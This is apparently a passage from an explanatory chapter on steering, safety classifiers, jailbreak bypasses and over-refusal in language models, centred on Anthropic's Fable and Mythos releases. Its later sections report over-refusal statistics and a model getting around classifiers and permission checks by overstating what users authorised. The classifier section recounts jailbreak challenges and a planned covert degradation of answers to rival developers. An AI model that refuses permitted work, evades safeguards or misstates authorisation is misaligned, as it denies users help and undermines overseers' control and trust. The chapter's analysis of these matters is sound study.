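How much access a method needs largely determines who can use it.

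| Access needed | Methods |
|---|---|
| Finished text | Best-of-*N* sampling |
| Token scores | Word lists, FUDGE, GeDi, DExperts |
| Input embeddings | TIDE |
| Internal state | Steering vectors, SASA |
| Internal state and gradients | PPLM |

A customer of a closed service can always generate several answers and keep the best, and can use token scores if the company reveals enough of them. FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts need these scores and also helper models that split text into the same tokens as the main model. Only the company can access the model's internal state. With an open-weight model, anyone can use every method in the table.

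The known public uses of activation steering are small. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* was a research demonstration that stayed online for 24 hours. The interpretability company Goodfire offered customers an API for steering features, but a February 2026 notice on its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* marks the API as deprecated. That same month, Guide Labs presented Steerling-8B, a model designed from the start to let users add or suppress concepts as it generates text. Nguyen (2026) describes the model on the company's behalf in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*.

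None of the safeguards that OpenAI describes for Astra steers the model token by token. But a company could use word lists or best-of-*N* sampling without outsiders noticing, so their absence from public descriptions is only weak evidence that companies don't use them. Of the methods compared here, only system prompts are clearly in everyday commercial use, and they also did best in the benchmarks.

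## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Tuning, system prompts and steering act on the model that writes the answer, whereas a separate safety classifier can stop an exchange even when that model would have complied. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, with no system prompt or classifier, the tuned model gave a harmless response to 94.7% of clearly harmful requests. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failures were responses that discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. Still, a company that can't accept one failure in 20 on weapons or cyberattacks needs another safeguard, such as a classifier.

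### From a written policy to a block

Constitutional classifiers, which Anthropic introduced in January 2025, are a well-documented example. Building one takes five steps:

1. The developer writes a policy, also called a constitution, that describes which content to allow and which to block. It might allow recipes for mustard but block recipes for mustard gas.
2. A language model writes many example requests and answers for each category, then translates and rephrases them to cover more languages and styles.
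3. The developer trains a smaller language model to tell the two groups apart, and adds ordinary harmless requests to the training data to reduce false positives.
4. The classifier gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses a threshold.
5. When a score exceeds the threshold, the service blocks the exchange or hands it to a weaker model.

If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the policy, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without touching the main model.

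Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. After every token, the second classifier estimated whether the finished answer would be harmful, and the system used that estimate to decide whether to stop generating. FUDGE makes the same kind of prediction but uses it to choose the next token.

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of them without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. In a public challenge the following month, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to beat a protected model. Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on a whole class of forbidden questions.

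### Reading the main model's internal state

A successor system, published in January 2026, is much cheaper to run because a simpler check comes first. This check is a probe, which computes a score from the main model's internal state *h*:

$$s=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

The developer fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* to labelled examples. The main model has already computed *h* to produce its answer, so the probe adds only a few thousand multiplications, compared with billions for each token the model generates.

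The probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a full classifier, which evaluates the request and the answer together. If the full classifier adds 24% to the compute for an exchange and the probe sends it only 5% of traffic, it adds 1.2% on average. Anthropic reported an actual increase of about 1%. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of attacks.

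Fable 5.1 uses the same two-stage design to screen for cyberattacks. To train these classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges and repeatedly added new attacks written by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it thinks these tasks would make widespread abuse possible.

### Rare harm and frequent false positives

A false-positive rate well under 1% sounds good, but harmful requests are also rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It stops 95 harmful sessions and blocks about 50,000 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged session is really harmful is

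$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.95\times 100}{0.95\times 100+0.005\times 9{,}999{,}900}\approx 0.0019$$

or about one in 527. The table shows how this changes with the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Harmful sessions stopped | Harmless sessions blocked | Harmless blocks per harmful session stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95 | 50,000 | 526 |
| 0.05% | 95 | 5,000 | 53 |
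| 0.001% | 95 | 100 | 1 |

Better detection barely reduces the number of harmless sessions blocked for each harmful one. A classifier that caught all 100 harmful sessions but still wrongly blocked 0.5% of harmless ones would block 500 harmless sessions for each harmful one. Adding a second stage helps much more. If the probe sends 5% of harmless sessions to the full classifier, which wrongly blocks 1% of those, the two stages together wrongly block 0.05% of harmless sessions.

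Whether 526 harmless blocks are too many depends on what the classifier prevents. Blocking every flagged session is worthwhile if missing a harmful one is more than 526 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Help with starting an epidemic would clearly meet that threshold, while rude language wouldn't. This is a good reason to use strict classifiers only for a few dangerous subjects, and to switch to a weaker model instead of refusing, so that each false positive does less harm.

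If letting a harmful request through is *M* times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the service should set its threshold to block any request whose odds of being harmful exceed 1 to *M*. If *M* is a million, it should block even a request that is 99.99% likely to be harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the band of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through.

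The classifier in the example still misses five harmful sessions. An attacker who fails can also try again, though repeated flags may draw attention to the account. Anthropic therefore also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, and since June 2026 it has kept all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days.

### One model, two products

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, only to a small group of organisations that defend important software, through Project Glasswing. On 9 June it launched two successors with identical weights. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with new classifiers, and gave Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity classifiers lifted. The public's protection from the model's hacking ability therefore depended largely on the classifiers.

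These classifiers screened for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competitor. When one of them flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the service told the user. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. In the example of 10 million sessions, 5% would be 500,000, ten times as many as the classifier with a 0.5% false-positive rate would block. The rate was high partly because the policy sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, including ordinary ones.

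Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It was no longer sure that this was enough, because well-funded groups might use the model for dangerous research and models had become better at real scientific work. Anthropic later estimated that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

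Before the launch, an outside bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, ran for more than 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. Fable 5 also complied with none of an external partner's single-message requests for help with cyberattacks. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

The first controversy was over a fourth safeguard, through which Anthropic planned to give slightly worse answers to people building frontier language models without telling them. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics objected that researchers would not know whether they were testing the real model. Anthropic gave way the next evening and switched to a visible fallback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains the original concern that Claude might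 speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. That concern could justify a block, but the only apparent reason to keep the block secret is to make it harder to evade.

### Complaints and disputed scores

The day after the launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model. The same question soon worked normally, but complaints continued for weeks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users' harmless requests triggered the classifiers and that some sessions stopped partway through a task.

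Independent testers couldn't easily tell which model had answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that Anthropic's coding application recorded a switch between models in a separate log, not in the answer. In the API, a flagged request produced a refusal unless the tester had turned on the fallback.

The testing company Vals AI therefore published two sets of scores.

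| Test | Opus 4.8 answers flagged questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall score hardly changed, but in science Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The 38-percentage-point difference comes from questions that Fable 5's classifiers blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. A customer doing ordinary office work might never notice the safeguards, but a biology student could be paying for Fable 5 and mostly getting Opus 4.8.

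The testers reported that the safeguards affected about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over. The flagged tasks may have been harder to begin with, so this gap is only a rough guide to how much the safeguards lowered performance. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests because the 30-day retention rule would have exposed its private questions.

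*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that neither kind of score is fully satisfactory, because testing without the classifiers measures a product the public can't buy, and testing with them measures something Anthropic can change at any time. This seems right, but both are useful: scores without the classifiers mainly to regulators, and scores with them to customers.

### The bypass and the export controls

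Fable 5 was available for three days before the US government intervened. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. After learning of their report, the government applied export controls to both models on 12 June. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals everywhere, including inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

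Anthropic disputes how serious the bypass was. In its own tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic argues that the bypass reached only the safety margin, where requests are probably harmless, and did not expose the hacking skills that make Mythos dangerous.

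Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, but the comparison with other models is a sensible test, because an attacker has little reason to break into a stronger model for information that a weaker, unrestricted one will provide. The government may still have been right to be concerned. A way into the safety margin is some evidence that the classifiers have other weaknesses, and nobody could know in three days how extensive those were.

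Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also produces more false positives during routine coding and debugging. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Some users then thought the model had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking company found the reason in only a day. The weights were the same, but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

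The dispute also showed that the industry had no common way to judge how bad a bypass is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available;
- how many kinds of harmful task it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

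If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first criterion of this scale. A universal jailbreak that spread online and gave access to Mythos's full abilities would score high on all four.

### Fewer blocks

On 7 August Anthropic announced an update that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Over several weeks the company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and could do more for doctors and nurses. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

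The 85% reduction is large, but it does not prove that the classifier improved, because a developer can also reduce false positives by raising the threshold. Anthropic did not publish the original number of fallbacks or the share of harmful requests that the new classifier misses. It said only that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that people could use for good or ill. However, the work on the policy and training data makes a real improvement likely.

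Version 5.1, released on 1 September, loosened the cybersecurity rules. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because people who defend software usually have its source code and attackers often don't. The classifiers also interfere less with defensive work, such as fixing known flaws and responding to attacks, though they still trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

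Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also reports an 85% reduction for biology, but this is probably the August reduction rather than a further one, because Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

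Anthropic also says that version 5.1 has a wider safety margin than before, yet fewer false positives. Both can be true, partly because the system card defines a false positive as a block that the policy was not meant to cause. If Fable 5.1 refuses to help a researcher examine a compiled program for an innocent reason, that refusal doesn't count as a false positive because the policy was meant to cause it, even though it hinders the researcher as much as an accidental block would. Some of the reduction in blocks also came from changing the policy, as with source code, rather than from better classification.

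The loosening does not seem to have made the safeguards much easier to defeat. In an internal test that gave an automated attacker up to 400 tries at a hacking task, Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on the new model without getting a complete working exploit from it alone. Another company, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to ask 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information for two. Fable 5.1's classifiers also achieved a near-perfect score on Anthropic's set of harmful cyber exchanges, but that set is too easy for them to reveal their weaknesses.

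### What the classifiers cost on a benchmark

Anthropic's report on version 5.1 directly measures how much the safeguards lower performance. Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 command-line tasks in subjects such as physics simulation, computational biology and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a difference of 5.1 percentage points between products with identical weights.

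The system card doesn't explain the difference. According to paddo, a footnote in Anthropic's announcement attributes it to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on unrelated tasks. If so, the whole difference comes from false positives.

Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so if the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is between 2.3 and 2.8 points. The true drop in score could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 points. For comparison, the upgrade from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 raised the score by 13.8 points. This is the only test of the new version for which the card's summary table lists separate scores for the two products. It probably overstates the drop in performance for people who don't do technical work.

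On cybersecurity itself, Fable 5.1's classifiers are meant to deny users the model's abilities entirely. Mythos 5.1 without safeguards turned known Firefox crashes into full working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic does not report scores on these tests for Fable 5.1, because its classifiers consistently triggered and its results were nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

### Access for verified users

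A security professional checking a client's network and a criminal preparing to attack it may type the same request. A classifier can't distinguish the two requests at any threshold, but information about the user might help. In the base-rate example, checking users' identities and purposes would create a group in which harmful sessions are even rarer, so the provider could reasonably block fewer of that group's requests.

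Anthropic first admitted the partners in Project Glasswing and planned to admit biomedical researchers later. By September, its Life Sciences Verification Program offered vetted researchers Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards, and Anthropic planned to add the model to a similar programme for cybersecurity. Until then, it recommended using Opus 5 through the cybersecurity programme for work that Fable 5.1 blocked. Large customers could also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes.

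Version 5.2, launched on 9 November, kept the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for access to Mythos through expanded versions of both programmes. The two products still differ only in their safeguards, mainly those for biology and cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

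Verification favours people at established organisations over students and independent researchers, who may have equally good reasons for asking. A vetted user can also misuse the model or lose control of an account, and the harm could be greater because fewer safeguards apply to vetted users.

### Hidden intent and imperfect protection

Even a very good classifier makes mistakes because legitimate and dangerous work can look the same, and this is clearest in biology. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on components of snake venom that cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers can exploit this overlap by presenting dangerous work as ordinary research. Training on more examples can help a classifier recognise a subject more accurately, but not identify a purpose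 that is missing from the text.

Anthropic also thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It aims to make successful attacks slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. Theoretical work supports this modest aim by showing that, under common cryptographic assumptions, no filter with much less computing power than the model it guards can catch every harmful request.

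Falling back to another model also has a small safety drawback. When Anthropic audited Fable 5.1 with its classifiers switched on, overall behaviour was slightly worse on several measures because the older models that took over were less well aligned. Those models were also less able to help with anything dangerous, so falling back to them is probably still worthwhile for serious misuse.

Classifiers mainly guard against users, but the main model can also get around them. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model got around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In these cases, the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

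## What users lose to safety measures

Most users who complained about Claude Fable 5 had triggered its classifiers, but tuning also has drawbacks. A tuned model may refuse harmless requests, serve some groups of people worse than others, and write with less variety than its base model. Someone also has to decide what the model should refuse, and users may disagree with the decision.

### Testing for over-refusal

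To measure over-refusal, researchers need requests that look dangerous but aren't. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 of them, written by hand in ten groups of 25. One group uses words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), another puts violent words in a safe setting such as a video game, and another asks for private facts about fictional characters. *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe prompts made by small edits to the safe ones, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Without the unsafe prompts, a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score.

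They read every answer and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Partial refusals include answers that refuse first and then help anyway. The table gives the results on the safe prompts.

| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
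| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts whose setting made them safe, including one about killing someone in the game Call of Duty. Röttger and colleagues think the models had become too sensitive to particular words. Mistral complied with even the most dangerous requests when it had no safety prompt. Adding one reduced this but made it refuse more harmless requests. GPT-4 did best overall, and most of its mistakes concerned the private details of fictional people.

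### Current models

The best models now rarely refuse harmless requests about everyday sensitive subjects. Anthropic tests its models on such requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of them without a system prompt, and 0.34% with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat application. That prompt also cut failures on clearly harmful requests from 5.3% to 0.5%, which seems well worth the small increase in refusals. But Anthropic wrote the test, and a score of zero can't show where a model's remaining problems are.

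Refusal rates for specialist work can vary widely between models. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three requests about designing proteins. The requests in each set involve the same work on three different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous organism such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and a toxin or a protein from a pathogen under the strictest controls. They gave each request to 19 models five times in May 2026. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. A third of the requests concerned ordinary human proteins, so the strictest model must have refused more than 80% of those. With the task and the level of risk held constant, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others.

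A low refusal rate can be just as bad a sign. The researchers also wrote 15 requests that any well-designed model should refuse, and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 attempts. To reward models for telling requests apart, the researchers use a measure called Youden's *J*:

$$J=P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{dual-use})-P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{benign})$$

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusals. A weakness of the measure is that it counts every refusal of a dual-use request as correct. One such request is for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, and that protein might be the start of an antidote.

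Many of these refusals probably came from the service around the model rather than the tuned model itself. Nearly all of Anthropic's (99.8%) carried the same reason code, and Weidener and colleagues attribute them more to that service than to the model's weights. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments, reports that a cybersecurity filter caused over 99% of refusals by four Claude models, including Fable 5, which refused 80% of the items. Users lose the same help either way, but a filter is easier to correct than a tuned model.

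Individual words still lead models to refuse legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 requests from people defending computer networks in an authorised competition. The models refused 12.2% of all requests. They refused 30.5% of those with words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without such words.

Researchers disagree about whether a safe model has to over-refuse. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a study of 32 models by Cui and colleagues in which the safer models also refused more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found no such relationship (a correlation of −0.03) among 21 open-weight models, most of them small or fairly old.

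| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Neither correlation shows what happens when a developer makes a particular model stricter. The 2023 Mistral result is more informative, and it suggests that a blunt instruction to be careful reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. But Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both, so developers can apparently reduce over-refusal without accepting more harm, at least on requests this simple.

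### From refusing to the safest useful answer

A refusal is also a crude response to a request that could be innocent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model handled two requests for the same technical figures on setting off a firework compound from a distance. The model gave the figures when the question read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious. It inferred the user's intent from the phrasing, which a malicious user can easily change.

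For GPT-5, OpenAI moved the judgement from the request to the answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores how helpful an answer is (*h*) and another how well it follows the safety policy (*s*), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

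$$r=h\times s$$

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as pointing to a safer way of reaching the user's goal. With invented scores, four answers to a risky question might compare like this:

| Answer | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General overview with safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

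The overview scores much higher than the bare refusal, which is the purpose of the method. But the response with a minor violation scores higher than both, so the formula alone does not keep a model strictly within the policy. Strict compliance also depends on how heavily the safety scorer penalizes small violations.

OpenAI tested the method on two pairs of models. The first pair differed only in safety training, while the second, o3 and GPT-5, also differed in many other ways. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour.

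| | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On biology prompts, an automatic grader rated 14.7% of them as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

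The controlled pair is good evidence that the method makes answers more helpful with little or no loss of safety, though the new model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit activity. In automatic scoring, helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, but this gain is less impressive than it looks. A bare refusal scores 1 and general safety advice scores 2, so replacing one with the other raises the score even if the user gets nothing they asked for.

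Some legitimate users also get less than before. GPT-5 withheld the firework figures that o3 had supplied and suggested that the user consult safety standards and the manufacturer's data. A licensed technician might find this more polite than a refusal but no more useful. Other researchers have tried the same idea with different tools. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, uses steering to add explanations and alternatives to the refusal.

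### Worse service for some groups

Detoxification can also degrade a model more for some groups of users than for others. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied several methods to the medium-sized GPT-2, including PPLM, GeDi and further training on clean text. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts text less well, on harmless tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned a minority identity.

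The effects of detoxification also varied by dialect. The original model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. With GeDi at an extreme setting, it was nearly 400 times as high. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not the quality of what it writes, so the researchers also had people compare the models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect. Every detoxified model stayed on topic less well when the prompt was in African-American English.

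Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments name the minority they attack. A classifier trained on such data learns to associate the dialect and the names of these groups with toxicity, and any method that relies on the classifier steers the language model away from both.

Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern when they used toxicity scores to filter the training data, so the bias can enter at any stage that depends on a scorer. Their model trained on unfiltered data predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but filtering worsened predictions more for text about women. Among ethnic groups, filtering worsened predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the model trained on unfiltered data had predicted best.

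They also asked people to check the automatic scores. After strong detoxification, human annotators judged most of the outputs that Perspective API rated above 0.75 to be non-toxic. In the most heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the outputs with a score above 0.5 contained the word "gay". The false positives are partly the base-rate problem again, since toxic output had become rare. Beyond some point, a developer who pushes the score lower may mainly be removing harmless mentions of minorities.

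Detoxification can also benefit the people it harms. For prompts in African-American English, filtering reduced human judges' average toxicity rating from 0.11 to 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1. After filtering, the judges found about the same toxicity for both dialects, but the Perspective classifier still rated responses to African-American English as more toxic. Welbl and colleagues think that less biased classifiers could ease the trade-off.

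Newer models show a related problem when they refuse harmless prompts that mention identity groups. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. Llama 3 8B refused to answer a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the ground that its answer might seem discriminatory. Protection was also uneven across models and groups. Airavata gave harmful answers to 9% of hostile prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any combination. These results support the older finding about identity mentions, but the study didn't test dialect, and larger commercial models might do better.

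### Less variety and less human behaviour

Preference tuning can also narrow what a model writes, because it ideally reweights each answer by the factor $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two good stories, and raters slightly prefer the first, giving them rewards of 1.2 and 1.0. At β = 1, tuning raises the first story's share only from 50% to 55%. At β = 0.1 it rises to 88%, and at β = 0.05 to 98%. A mild average preference can thus nearly eliminate an alternative that many readers would have liked, much as a mild preference for agreement can become sycophancy.

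Some current models seem to lack variety. Specialists who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on biology for Anthropic reported that it tended to reach the same design however they prompted it. Preference tuning is not necessarily the cause, since the model might have known only one good design.

There is better evidence on a related loss to users. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predict what people do in psychology experiments. They collected transcripts of about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a string of letters was an English word and another if it was not. A model reads the instructions and the earlier trials, then gives a probability to each possible response. Its score is the pretraining loss on the response the person made, so lower is better.

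A model can do badly on this measure by favoring correct answers more strongly than people do. Suppose people choose the correct answer to a puzzle 70% of the time. A model that gives that answer a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives it a probability of 0.95 would be better at solving the puzzle, but its average loss is 0.93 because it predicts people's choices less accurately.

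In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version did. The average difference was a Cohen's *d* of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and both of these values are small. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a random score from the instruction-tuned model would be worse than a random one from its base model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

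But the gap seems to be growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models got better at predicting people. It was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Overconfidence alone doesn't explain the gap, because a model that was only overconfident would still pick the most common human response at least as often as before, and the post-trained models picked it less often.

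This loss matters most to people who use a model to simulate human beings. Binz and colleagues mention simulated patients for training psychiatrists, simulated students for designing lessons, and forecasts of how the public will respond to a policy. Adding details such as the participant's age and nationality to the prompt hardly helped to predict that person's behaviour. For most other purposes, the loss is harmless or even welcome. Someone who asks about a drug interaction wants the correct answer, not a realistic sample of what people believe.

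Safety tuning is not the only cause of this loss. The study compares base models with fully post-trained ones, and training for reasoning and for images also widened the gap. The loss is not inevitable, and Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from earlier experiments, predicted people's behavior better than it did before fine-tuning, with an average improvement of 0.28 in experiments it had not seen. Researchers can use such a model or a base model, though developers don't always release base versions of their largest models.

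### Who decides what is safe

All these measurements depend on someone's judgment of which requests are harmless and which answers are toxic, and people often disagree. Welbl and colleagues had at least three annotators rate each text, and their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Some of the disagreement between individuals follows group lines, as when annotators misread a dialect they don't speak. The researchers also decided that a model should not use slurs that minorities have reclaimed, because a model doesn't belong to any group, but they acknowledged that this would be wrong for some applications.

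A change in company policy can suddenly change which requests a model answers. OpenAI used to refuse requests that looked like they sought advice on wrongdoing. With safe completions, it began to judge whether an answer would make harmful action materially easier. A question about how car thieves operate could then receive a broad overview, even though the question was just as dangerous as before.

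Developers set very different limits on what their models will answer. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) compares models on 166 prompts of kinds that leading models usually refuse. A higher score mostly means fewer refusals. Hermes 4 scored 57 in its reasoning mode, Grok 4 scored 51 and GPT-5 scored 11. The ranking should be read with some caution because Hermes 4's developers wrote the test, but a gap that large is unlikely to be an accident. Weidener and colleagues found that refusal of biology requests depended heavily on the company, with no clear difference between American and Asian developers.

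A safety policy can also favor authority by default. *Blind Refusal* describes models that refuse to help people get around a rule, without considering whether the rule is unjust or absurd or whether the authority behind it is legitimate. These requests involve breaking rules, so a test like XSTest would not count the refusals as errors. Whether they are errors is a moral question on which people could disagree even if they agreed on all the facts.

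In the developers' defence, any model they release reflects a choice, even one that answers everything or a base model, which inherits the views of whoever wrote most of the web. Companies can publish their rules and let people argue with them, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec and Anthropic with Claude's constitution. Criticism sometimes leads to changes. After an early version of XSTest and other complaints, Meta dropped the Llama 2 system prompt that had caused many refusals. When the XSTest researchers told Mistral about its model's dangerous answers, the company added a safety prompt that users could turn on.

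Published principles don't explain why a system refuses a particular request. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 harmless choices between a gamble and a certain reward. In one task, the system refused 89% of the time when the gamble was listed first and 1% of the time when the certain reward was. The researchers couldn't find out why because the safety filter returned only a refusal code, without a reason. An ordinary user would have even less information for disputing a refusal.

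## Changing the pretraining data instead

Refusals and classifiers would matter less if the model had never learned anything dangerous. The argument for control after pretraining depends on the assumption that nobody can clean the corpus well enough at an acceptable cost, and audits of web text support this for hateful language. But an audit only shows how many pages are bad. Measuring how a change to the corpus affects a model requires training a new model on the changed text, which costs far more than tuning an existing one. Most of the larger experiments of this kind date from 2025 and 2026.

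### Early attempts

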